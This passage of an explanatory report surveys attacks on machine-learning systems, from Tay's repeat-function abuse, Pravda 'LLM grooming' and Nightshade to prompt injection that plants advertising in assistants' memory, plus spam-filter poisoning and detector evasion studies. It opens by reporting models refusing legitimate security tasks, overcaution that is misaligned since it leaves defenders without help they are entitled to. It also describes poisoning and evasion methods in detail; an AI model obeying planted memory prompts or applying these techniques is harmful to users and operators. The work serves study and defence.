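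Models sometimes refuse security tasks even when no attacker has tried to trigger a refusal. When Cisco Talos compared 66 combinations of language models and reasoning settings for security work, higher reasoning settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked answers. In its August 2026 newsletter, Talos warned that refusals can slow or stop an investigation, and that waiting for a person to step in may give an attacker time to finish. Talos wants security teams to control their own guardrails and be able to suspend particular ones when authorised. This would prevent many refusals, but the model's provider has to allow it, and somebody has to make sure that only the security team uses the unrestricted version.

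JFrog, ESET and Sublime's Wescott also recommend keeping detection methods that don't use a language model. A simple rule could find several suspicious features of the Shai-Hulud file. For example, its package should have contained only type definitions, which describe data and don't need to run anything, yet the package started a program when installed. According to the analysis that Schneier quotes, fixed patterns and behavioural rules also still work against Hades. Juraj Janosik of ESET told Help Net Security that some of the other detection layers may be cheaper and more reliable than a complex AI model.

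JFrog and ESET sell such layers, but the case for using them doesn't depend on trusting either company. A comment that misleads a language model has no effect on a program that monitors what the malware does. Cloudflare's own rules had already blocked all 100 scripts in its test, including those that the language models missed. The comparison is biased in the rules' favor, because the test included only scripts they had blocked. A language model might catch some scripts that the rules miss, which is a reason to use both.

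## Chatbots and models that learn from the public

Many chatbots, image generators and AI assistants take in material from anyone, and people have tried to corrupt that material. Their motives vary more than those of fraudsters. A spammer or document forger makes money by getting a harmful item past a check, and hopes nobody notices. People who attack these systems may want a laugh, political influence, control over their own pictures, or customers. Some attack openly, like the reviewers who gave CNN's app one star. An operator can discourage fraud by making it cost more than it earns, but that does little to deter someone who expects no income.

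### Tay: repeated or learned?

On Wednesday, 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot on Twitter that imitated a young American woman. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that the chatbot would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within 24 hours Tay had posted racist, sexist and xenophobic messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

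A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" (eWeek, *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). On the Friday, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised in a blog post (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). He wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this specific attack. According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), a student newspaper, users could tell Tay to repeat a message, and Tay would post it.

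A chatbot can post what a user dictates without learning from it. The message appears under Tay's name, which is embarrassing, but Tay's replies to other users do not change. The attack would count as poisoning only if users' messages had entered the data from which Tay formed its replies, so that it later gave offensive answers to people who had not provoked them. A chatbot that uses the current conversation to form its replies may also respond to repeated insults with an insult, but retain nothing from the exchange afterward.

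Reporters at the time thought Tay had learned from its users. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, described it as an experiment in real-time machine learning, and eWeek wrote that Tay began by parroting users and later generated offensive posts of its own. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, a student's account from a year later, adds that Tay used people's responses to refine its conversational model. None of these accounts gives the number of posts Tay parroted or the number it generated itself, and Microsoft has never published those figures. Even an offensive post that nobody dictated is weak evidence of poisoning, because a model can pick up such language from its original training text.

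Microsoft could have found out whether users had changed what Tay learned by putting the same harmless questions to two copies, one saved at launch and one saved at withdrawal. Offensive answers from only the second copy would have shown that they had. The repair also depends on the cause, because an engineer can remove a repeat function in minutes, but undoing poisoning means finding and deleting the bad data or going back to an older copy.

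Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online on 30 March while testing it, and it posted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter reported that the engineers had by then suppressed the racist and sexist remarks. This doesn't show where those remarks came from either, since a filter on Tay's output would suppress them whatever their origin.

Users clearly meant to make Tay misbehave, and they succeeded. But the public evidence shows only that they abused a repeat function, and whether anyone poisoned a model remains unknown. Because Tay posted in public, users could also see at once which tricks worked, an advantage that spammers lack.

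### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced its administration to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

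Hardly anyone reads these sites. The web analytics company SimilarWeb estimated that one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project reported that the network's Telegram channels averaged only 43 followers, and warned that the network was probably meant to influence AI models rather than attract readers. It called the practice "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the project's researchers wrote more cautiously of a "potential intent" to make chatbots reproduce propaganda.

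The best evidence of intent is a January 2025 talk in Moscow by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist who lives there. He told a roundtable that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. His remarks show that pro-Russian propagandists had the idea, but not that the people who run the Pravda network were acting on it. The network may instead have published millions of articles that nobody read because a contractor wanted to impress his funders with the number.

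Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), they tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. They put each claim to each chatbot in three styles: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22%, and gave no real answer in the rest, according to the full text reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

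*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, October 2025) reported a much lower rate. The researchers asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions on 22 April from Manchester and Bern, repeating each question four times in each place because chatbots' answers vary.

| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 claims, each in 3 styles | 13 |
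| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The tests differ far more in how often chatbots repeated a falsehood than in how often they linked to the network. Much of the difference in repetition probably comes from the questions. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written as if by someone trying to spread misinformation, some with instructions meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards, and the published results don't break the rate down by prompt style. Those 150 prompts could in theory account for most of the 151 repetitions, but other prompts also produced some. Four of the ten chatbots repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump in response to a plain question, and six repeated a false claim that Ukraine's president had banned Trump's social network when the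 question assumed it was true.

The results also depend on how answers are scored. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts or its coding scheme, and that it mixed claims the chatbot had repeated with claims it had flagged as disinformation. Under NewsGuard's published rules, an answer that repeats a claim with a caveat urging caution still counts as repeating it, but an answer that identifies the claim as misinformation counts as a "debunk". The complaint about mixing therefore seems right only for answers with caveats.

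The later test's timing probably helped the chatbots. Five of the test's 13 questions came from examples in NewsGuard's report, which had been public for more than six weeks. By then, a chatbot that searched the web could find the report, and the companies had had time to correct those answers.

Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. The three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, produced no links to Pravda. The five from NewsGuard produced 14, and five narrow questions modelled on stories found only on Pravda sites produced 20. Only four of these 34 answers used the link to support a false claim. About a third of the others presented the network's sites as one side of "conflicting reports", a poor description of a propaganda outlet.

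Links to Pravda sites can't explain most of the 21 false answers in the academic test. Google's Gemini gave 14 of them, judging by its rate of 13.5% in each city, but never linked to a Pravda site. It may have learned the claims in training, found them through a source it didn't cite, or guessed. The researchers doubt that guessing explains the errors, partly because several chatbots gave the same wrong answers. But the questions were yes-or-no, so guesses could easily match by chance.

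As with Tay, it matters whether the system learned anything. If a chatbot finds a Pravda article by searching the web while it prepares an answer, the input has been manipulated but the model stays the same. If a company trains a model on text that includes the article, that is poisoning. At least some of NewsGuard's cases came from web searches. One chatbot cited an article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its report, and a company could hardly have trained and released a new model in that time.

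NewsGuard also claimed that the 3.6 million articles were "now incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems, but the chatbots in its audit cited only 92 of them. Still, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found references to the network on Wikipedia, which AI companies commonly use for training. Blocking the network's own sites therefore might not keep all of its claims out of training data.

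Data voids and deliberate manipulation are compatible explanations, because flooding the web works best on topics that nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately and doesn't seem to pick neglected topics. An experiment could separate the effect of volume from that of scarcity by comparing obscure false claims with equally little reliable coverage, some published by the network hundreds of times and others only once or twice. Flooding would be having an effect if chatbots repeated the heavily published claims more often, whereas scarcity would be enough to explain the repetition if they repeated both kinds equally.

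The companies could also run the same questions with the network's sites removed from the search results, and then with search switched off, to find out whether a false answer came from a retrieved page or from the model. To prove poisoning, somebody would have to train one model with the network's articles and another without them, then compare their answers. Establishing the network's purpose with confidence would require its internal records or an account from someone who worked on it.

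### Nightshade

Nightshade is a free tool for artists who don't want companies to train image generators on their work. The team that built it, led by University of Chicago computer scientist Ben Zhao, has published what it does and why. The tool changes a picture in ways that people barely notice but that mislead a model in training. A model that learns from an altered picture of a motorcycle might take it for a coffee mug, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*. The caption can still be accurate, as the labels were in the "invoice" example.

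Zhao's team proposed Nightshade as a defence against web scrapers (programs that collect pictures in bulk) that ignore owners' requests not to take their work. It is also a form of protest, and could succeed without damaging a model if the threat led companies to decide that buying pictures was cheaper than cleaning stolen ones. A fraudster, by contrast, would gain nothing from such a threat. Michigan Public (2023) reported before Nightshade's release that it would affect only future training, not models already trained.

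In experiments first published in October 2023, the team found that a moderate number of attacks on separate prompts could leave a model unable to produce proper images for any prompt. Zhao later told an audience that after 500 poisoned prompts a model generates only random pixels. These results come from a laboratory, where the researchers chose the training data.

The attack needs fewer pictures than the size of modern training sets suggests. Suppose a company trains a model on a billion pictures, of which 2,000 show a particular breed of dog. If artists alter 200 of those, they have changed only 0.00002% of the collection but 10% of the pictures that teach the model about that breed. To ruin the model for everything, they would have to alter pictures of many other subjects too, and the company would have to collect the altered pictures without noticing them.

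People downloaded Nightshade more than 250,000 times in five days, according to The Week's *Nightshade*. By June 2025, Nightshade and Glaze, the same team's older tool for disguising an artist's style, had together reached almost nine million downloads, according to University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025). University of Chicago Magazine puts Glaze alone at almost seven million, but the two counts may come from different dates, so the difference is only a rough guide to Nightshade's share. Download counts also don't measure how many altered pictures artists have posted, or how many of those a company has used.

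Nobody has publicly shown that Nightshade harmed a commercial model, though a company that suffered damage would have little reason to announce it. Still, companies can test a new model before releasing it and keep the old one if the new one is worse. They may also be able to clean the pictures before training on them. Researchers at Cambridge and two other universities built LightShed, which detects pictures altered with known tools and removes the alterations. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) goes further and argues that ordinary image software can defeat such protection.

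The Cambridge team published its work as a warning to artists, and experts told Scientific American that such tools are no long-term solution. If a company responded to detection by leaving the artists' pictures out of its training data, some artists might still get what they wanted, but those who hoped to damage the model would be disappointed.

According to University of Chicago Magazine, Zhao also said that Nightshade can't interfere with classifiers. Most security tools that use machine learning are classifiers, so Nightshade itself doesn't threaten them.

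### Planting preferences in an assistant's memory

Some AI assistants store facts about a user, such as a preference for formal answers, and consult them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to plant advertising in this stored memory. A company's website offers a button for an AI summary of the page. Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. This is prompt injection, which malware writers also use against AI scanners, but here the effect is meant to last into later conversations.

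Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. The introduction to their report gives the number of prompts as "over 50", but the detailed account gives 50. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, incorrectly gives the figure as "over 50 companies", apparently a confusion of the prompts with the companies that wrote them.

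The researchers called the technique widespread, but their counts are hard to interpret. They don't give the number of links they examined, the number of emails that contained the 50 prompts, or the number of people who clicked. Their count also misses website buttons whose links never appeared in an email. They found free tools that add such buttons to a website, so more companies will probably try the technique.

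Microsoft didn't measure whether the prompts changed recommendations. It wrote that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, but gave no success rates. In a demonstration with a fictional website, an assistant did save the site in its memory as a trusted source. But this doesn't prove that the assistant later recommended anything different, and the harm Microsoft described, such as a finance chief signing a contract with the wrong supplier, was hypothetical. A fair test would be to ask the same buying question many times from two accounts that differ only in the planted entry, and count how often the assistant recommends the company to each.

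Microsoft and MITRE's ATLAS both call this memory poisoning. The term fits loosely because the planted text can distort later answers, but nobody retrains the model. The assistant rereads the stored text along with new requests. The damage is therefore limited to the person who clicked, who can delete the entry, whereas a skewed spam filter misjudges mail for everyone who uses it.

All the prompts came from real businesses, including a security vendor, rather than from hackers or scammers. A business that wants customers has to name itself in the planted text, so anyone who inspects the link can see who benefits. Complaints, bad publicity or a lawsuit could deter it more easily than they could deter a spammer using a false name. Defences may also be improving. Microsoft said that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its Copilot assistant, though it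 gave no comparable results for other companies' products.

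## Researchers' tests of filters and security products

Researchers can measure the damage from an attack even if no criminal has tried it. However, their result applies only under the conditions of the test, such as the attacker's knowledge, the number of attempts and the design of the system.

Researchers have studied spam filters especially closely. Between 2004 and 2008, several groups attacked the kinds of filter in everyday use. Some attacks had almost no effect, while others made a filter work so badly that nobody would want to keep using it.

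### Which added words help spam pass

Filter companies disagreed about whether spammers could beat a Bayesian (word-counting) filter by adding innocent words. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) pointed out that each company's opinion suited its product. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, claimed that the trick worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, claimed that it had little or no effect.

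Graham-Cumming, who worked on the free filter POPFile, had tested the trick in 2004. He added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then simulated a spammer who received feedback from a remote image in each message, which showed whether the message had arrived. He trained a second filter on this feedback to identify the words that had helped. After 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that would get spam past that user's filter. Few spammers would send 10,000 messages to reach one person, and the feedback only works if the user's mail program loads remote images.

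Results also varied from filter to filter. Graham-Cumming reports that 50 common English words were enough for Wittel and Wu to get a spam message past SpamBayes in 2004, but that another filter, CRM-114, resisted the same trick. Wittel and Wu's test messages had almost no headers, the lines at the top of an email that record its sender and route. In *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a message to the SpamBayes developers' list, Pitt objected that real spam passes through mail servers, which add these lines. The filter would normally have had more evidence to use, though Pitt didn't know how much difference it would have made.

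Users also disagreed. Montanaro (2004), in *Spammers Attempts to Circumvent Baynesian Filter*, replied to a SpamBayes user who had noticed more and more spam ending in short stories or lists of innocent words. More than half of this user's spam scored no higher than "suspect". Montanaro received plenty of spam and had no such problem, so he asked whether the user was still training the filter on the messages it misclassified. Two mailboxes are too few to settle the disagreement, but his question about training proved relevant.

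In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek calculated how many words a spammer would have to add to get a message past a filter. They trained two filters, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label. Maximum entropy adjusts the weights of all words together to separate spam from good mail as well as possible.

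In both filters, each word raises or lowers a message's score, and the filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. (Naive Bayes multiplies word ratios, but taking logarithms turns this into addition.) Lowd and Meek scaled the scores so that the median blocked spam message was 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through.

Adding random dictionary words to a message made it look more like spam, because so many spammers were already doing this. Adding common English words helped a little, but a spammer would usually have needed more than 1,000 of them. Words that occur often in ordinary English but seldom in spam worked best for a spammer without access to the filter, and anyone can find them because spam is easy to collect. A spammer who could also send test messages to the filter needed far fewer words.

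| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes: words needed | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words needed | Maximum entropy: test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From public word counts (best collection) | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| The first good words that testing revealed | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| The best words that testing revealed | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter, but it was easier to defeat by testing. It relied heavily on a few words, so adding nine of them to a typical spam message could cancel out the evidence against it. When Lowd and Meek retrained the filter with smaller weights, the attacker needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

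Whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending depends on how many people the filter protects. Lowd and Meek thought that sending 100,000 would be reasonable to get 10 million spam messages delivered, but that even 10,000 might be too many against a filter with only 1,000 accounts behind it. This supports Graham's hope that personal filters would protect people, since the effort of studying one would help a spammer reach only one reader. However, Lowd and Meek used the same filters for all users because they had too few labelled messages from each person to train personal ones.

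The only remedy they found effective was frequent retraining, because a word that spammers overuse soon stops being a sign of good mail. In their experiment, padding spam with words found by testing cut the naive Bayes filter's blocked spam by 63% to 87%, and the maximum entropy filter's by more than 99%. They then added 5,000 newer messages, including correctly labeled padded spam, to the training data and gave the new messages extra weight. Both filters went back to blocking about as much spam as before the attack.

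The final test favoured retraining, because its padded spam drew on the same word lists as the padded spam in the new training data, and because Lowd and Meek chose the extra weight by trying values on the test messages. A spammer with a new list would have an advantage until the next retraining. Lowd and Meek wrote that they assumed, and hoped, that operators could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

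### Making SpamBayes reject good mail

Adding words to get spam delivered is evasion, although Graham-Cumming and others called it poisoning. Graham-Cumming also tried an attack that changed what the filter learned. He flooded a naive Bayes filter with junk messages, each containing a different meaningless word, to dilute its evidence against real spam. The filter's detection rate fell from 99.8% to just under 97%, but it became slightly better at recognising good mail. It took 341,700 junk messages to get 101 spam messages delivered, or about 3,400 for each. The attack also relied on the filter training itself automatically on its own verdicts. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

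It is easier to make a filter reject good mail. Stern, Mason and Shepherd showed this in 2004 by adding common English words to the spam that a filter learned from. In one of their two tests, the share of blocked messages that were good mail rose from 16% to 33%.

Four years later, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They imagined an organisation that trains one filter on everyone's mail and retrains it regularly, for instance every week. The attacker can get messages into the training data and write anything in the body, but cannot freely choose the headers. As in the "invoice" example, the filter learns the attacker's messages as spam, so the attacker does not need false reports.

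SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1:

score of a word = share of spam containing it ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of good mail containing it)

SpamBayes moves the scores of rarely seen words towards neutral, then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words into a score for the whole message. By default, it labels a message good if it scores up to 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" if it scores in between. Nelson and colleagues regard an "unsure" label on a good message as nearly as bad as a false positive, because the user has to search another folder or sort the mail by hand.

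In a dictionary attack, the attacker fills each message with tens of thousands of words so that the filter learns to treat ordinary vocabulary as a sign of spam. Suppose SpamBayes has learned from 5,000 good and 5,000 spam messages, and a supplier's name occurs in 10 of the good messages and 2 of the spam messages. The name's spam score is 0.17. If the filter then learns 101 hostile messages as spam, all containing the name, the score rises to 0.91. The score of a common word that occurs in 1,000 good messages and 250 spam messages rises only from 0.20 to 0.26. The attack works because the filter relies heavily on rare words to identify a person's good mail, and about a hundred hostile messages can outweigh the few times it has seen each of those words.

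The researchers used real mail from the company Enron mixed with spam. After they added 101 hostile messages to a training set of 10,000, or 1% of the total, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of good mail. The attacker's words in this version came from online discussion groups, and they did more damage than words from a standard English dictionary because they included slang and common misspellings. The attack hardly changed how SpamBayes treated spam, so a spammer would benefit only if users gave up and switched the filter off.

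The 1% figure counts messages, and the hostile messages were much longer than usual. At 2%, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other training mail combined, so each was more than 300 times as long as an average message. In a message to the SpamBayes mailing list titled *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) suggested limiting how many words the filter learns from any one message. If the limit were 1,000, an attacker who wanted to put each of 90,000 words into 101 messages would have to send about 9,000 messages, almost as many as in the organisation's whole training set. An attacker targeting fewer words would need fewer messages.

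A second attack, the focused attack, targets one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid will probably include, perhaps the names of the rival and its products. The researchers added 300 such messages to a mailbox of 5,000. An attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the expected message changed its classification 60% of the time, and a well-informed attacker could keep it out of the inbox 90% of the time. With 100 attack messages and half of the words guessed, the attack succeeded 32% of the time. These percentages are rough because the researchers used only 20 target messages.

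Nelson and colleagues tested two defences. The first, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), checks each message before the filter learns from it. RONI trains a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the candidate message, and compares the two versions on 50 others. It repeats the test five times with different samples. If the candidate makes the filter noticeably worse, the operator leaves it out of training. Every dictionary message made the small filter misjudge at least 6.8 more good messages on average, while ordinary spam caused at most 4.4 more errors of this kind. A cut-off between these values rejected all the dictionary messages and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test.

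RONI needs five extra rounds of training for every incoming message, though the rounds are small. More seriously, it can't detect focused attacks, because a message written to block next week's bid does no visible harm to how the filter sorts mail the organisation already has.

The second defence leaves the hostile messages in the training data and adjusts the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of good mail and spam alike, so higher thresholds might still separate them. The researchers trained SpamBayes on half of the data and used the other half to choose new thresholds. SpamBayes then never classified good mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when only 1% of the training messages were hostile, so users would have had to sort out most of the spam themselves.

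Mason, who co-wrote the 2004 study, had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since, but he still thought RONI might be worth adding. Van Gasse (2008) replied that he thought he was already doing much the same thing intuitively when he trained a filter by hand. That might work for one mailbox, but not for a large mail service.

### Misleading worm and network detectors

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. In their 2006 paper *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song attacked Polygraph, a system they had designed to write worm signatures automatically. One version of Polygraph collects samples of a worm, finds the features they all share, and blocks any traffic that contains all of those features.

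The attacker gives the worm hundreds of irrelevant features, which Polygraph includes in its signature. Later copies of the worm leave one out and no longer match. Polygraph corrects the signature as soon as it receives such a copy, but the next copies leave out another feature. More careful labelling wouldn't help, because all the samples are copies of the worm and are correctly labelled.

The researchers implemented a related attack, in which each copy carries a random selection of irrelevant features, with a real exploit for a web server. The results matched their predictions. They then modelled an outbreak among a million vulnerable computers, with Polygraph watching 1,000 internet addresses. In the time it takes for the worm to hit one of these addresses, it also reaches about 1 in 1,000 of the remaining vulnerable computers. If Polygraph needs five samples, the share of computers infected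 before it has a correct signature is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

With 400 irrelevant features to eliminate one at a time, it needs 400 samples:

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

The attack thus increases the number of infected computers from about 5,000 to 330,000. The model favors the defender, because in it every new signature reaches all computers instantly.

Another version of Polygraph used naive Bayes and withstood this attack, but not one in which the attacker adds features that also occur together in a small share of ordinary traffic, say 5% of requests. The operator then has to choose between blocking these harmless requests and letting the worm through.

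Newsome and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet widely deployed systems that write signatures automatically, so they exposed a design weakness before criminals had any reason to exploit it. Antivirus companies' later trouble with altered clean files showed that hostile samples can mislead such systems in practice. But those files caused false positives, while most of the damage in the Polygraph model comes from false negatives.

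Network operators face a similar problem when they watch for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. Some detectors use principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method, to find a few patterns that account for most of the variation in normal traffic. Traffic that doesn't fit these patterns sets off an alarm. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) used measurements from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main connection points, to test how an attacker could distort the patterns in advance.

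In the researchers' test, the attacker controlled one connection point and, in the week before the planned flood, sent extra traffic in widely varying amounts. The detector learned that large swings on that route were normal. Without this preparation, the detector missed 4% of floods. Extra traffic averaging 4% of the normal volume on the affected links doubled that rate, and 10% raised it to 24%. A slower attacker, who increased the volume by 5% a week for three weeks, had a 50% chance of going unnoticed.

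The attacker in these tests has two unusual advantages. He controls part of the network, and *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) makes clear that he also knows the operator uses this kind of detector. A spammer needs neither advantage to get a message into a filter's training data.

Using more patterns didn't protect the detector, so Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, developed a defence against poisoning that replaces PCA with a statistical method less influenced by extreme values. In the group's fuller experiments, poisoning raised the original detector's rate of missed attacks eight- to tenfold, and the replacement roughly halved the attacker's success. If the starting rate was again 4%, the original detector would have missed 32% to 40% of floods and the replacement perhaps 16% to 20%. The replacement was less effective than the original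 on clean data, so an operator whose data nobody poisoned would be better off with the original.

### Tests of products in service

Outsiders usually know much less about a product in service. In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, an online service that used machine learning to detect malicious PDFs. They divided an attacker's knowledge into three parts: the training data, the features that the model examines, and the learning algorithm. Even simple attacks considerably reduced PDFrate's scores for malicious files. A defence that PDFrate's developers had proposed helped only against the attack they had expected.

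In 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber reported that it could get malware past Cylance's learned detector by adding harmless material to the files. Skylight had first studied the product's inner workings, so it knew more than someone who sees only the verdicts. It reported that the method worked on about 90% of 384 malicious files. The vendor, BlackBerry Cylance, replied that the method bypassed one component under certain circumstances and was not universal, and it fixed the weakness.

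The Proofpoint case of the same year required less access, because the company's email filter wrote its scores into message headers, where recipients could read them. Researchers used the scores to train a copy of the model, which showed them what kind of email would score better. The public register of software flaws lists this as CVE-2019-20634. The entry establishes that outsiders could learn from the scores, but it doesn't record how many malicious emails got through as a result.

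Apruzzese and colleagues obtained better data on the effort involved from the organisers' records of a 2021 competition. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter them to evade seven learned detectors without changing how the pages looked to a visitor. They couldn't inspect the detectors, but they could submit as many pages as they liked, and each detector returned an estimated probability that the page was phishing. An evasion counted if that probability was below 0.1.

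Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors within the 42 days. The organisers broke ties by the number of queries each team had sent.

| Place | Queries | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Two Kaspersky researchers; finished on day 42 |
| Second | 343 | Not reported |
| Third | 608 | One person; finished on day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human work |

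Apruzzese and colleagues use these results to argue that researchers shouldn't measure the effort an attack takes only by counting queries. The winners saved queries by using their detailed knowledge of how web pages work, which also takes effort to acquire. They had planned to train a copy of the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped the plan when they saw how few the leading team had used. Elapsed time is an imperfect measure too. The winners deliberately waited to see how others did, so the 42 days probably overstate how long they worked.

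The perfect scores show that skilled people could defeat all seven detectors, but not how well an average phisher would have done, because the table lists only successful teams and most contestants were security enthusiasts. But a phisher can write a new page and needs to get it past only the product that protects his victim, whereas a perfect score required getting ten given pages past all seven detectors.

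Tests like these are a small part of the research. Apruzzese and colleagues examined all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that four leading security conferences published between 2019 and 2021. Of these papers, 63% included experiments on images and 5% included experiments on malware, phishing or network intrusions. Only 20% included an experiment on a real system. Most of the success rates in these papers therefore come from tests on models that criminals have no reason to attack.

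The product tests are also old, dating from 2014, 2019 and 2021. Vendors have had years to change their detectors, so the success rates don't show how the same products would perform now. The 2026 experiments tested a different kind of tool, language-model analysers.

### How close the tests come to real conditions

The SpamBayes result depends on hostile mail reaching the training data. Nelson and colleagues considered three ways this could happen. An organisation may train on all its mail. It may train on a selection labelled by people, who will correctly label the hostile messages as spam. Or it may train only on the filter's mistakes, so the attacker must also write messages that the current filter misjudges. This third arrangement makes the attack harder, but the attacker wastes less effort, because any message that gets through and annoys a user is likely to become training data.

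The size of the training set matters at least as much. In an organisation with 10,000 training messages, 1% is about 100 messages, which one person can send in an afternoon. Against a service that trains on 100 million messages, an attacker would need about a million, each hundreds of times longer than normal. These would be hard to overlook, and limits on what one sender can contribute would make the attack harder still. The dictionary attack is therefore most plausible against a small organisation that trains its own filter. The focused attack is also more worrying there, because a competitor for a contract has a motive and can guess what a bid will say.

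Hiding scores, as Bursztein recommends, would have stopped the method used against Proofpoint and made the phishing competition harder. It wouldn't have stopped Lowd and Meek's word tests, because a spammer using them only needs to know whether each message reached the inbox. Deliberately giving some wrong answers wouldn't help much either, because the spammer can repeat a test and go by the majority of results. The extra errors would also hurt honest users.

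Limits on the number of tests are more effective, but they don't affect all attackers equally. Facebook's check for automated activity would probably detect thousands of rapid attempts, like those of the team in fourth place. The winners' 320 queries, spread over six weeks, come to fewer than eight a day. Testing even one page against the commercial phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied takes time, because the attacker has to subscribe to the company's product, visit his own phishing page and wait to see whether it appears on a list of blocked sites.

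A test of one learned component also leaves out the rest of the product. SpamBayes relied entirely on its learner, so a corrupted word score directly affected what users saw. Nelson and colleagues note that SpamAssassin has a similar word-based learner but combines its score with other checks. The same hostile training mail might raise the learner's spam score for a good message without pushing the total over the blocking limit.

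Other defenses can't always catch what a detector misses. If a phishing page passes every detector in a browser, the last check may be the person looking at it, and the competition's rules required the altered pages to look unchanged. When a detector misses a denial-of-service attack, the target's users will soon notice that its website has stopped working, so poisoning the detector only delays the operator in tracing and stopping the flood.

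## How often it happens: field samples, incident collections and surveys

Nobody knows what share of the items classified by machine-learning security tools are attacks on those tools. An operator knows how many messages or web pages its tool classified in a month, but not how many an attacker had altered to deceive it. A successful evasion looks ordinary in the logs because the tool has recorded a harmful item as harmless.

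A fall in the number of detected attacks can mean that attackers have given up or that they have become better at evading detection. Suppose attackers send 1,000 altered messages and a filter catches 900. The operator can count at most 900 attempts. If the attackers improve until the filter catches only 300, the operator's count falls by two-thirds even though the number of attacks is the same.

Companies seldom publish even the attempts they can count. Outside accounts of a fraud or an infection rarely identify the component that failed, so it is often unclear whether to count the case. This was true of the Hong Kong lender that accepted a face swap. Researchers have tried to fill these gaps by searching samples of real traffic, counting entries in incident collections and surveying practitioners.

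### Phishing pages that confused a detector

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evasion among web pages that a commercial phishing detector could not classify with confidence. The detector examines screenshots. One classifier identifies logos, another compares pages visually, and another looks for forms that ask for a user's details. The detector combines their results into a score and, if the score is clear, blocks or allows the page automatically. Otherwise it sends the page to human analysts, whose answers help improve the system.

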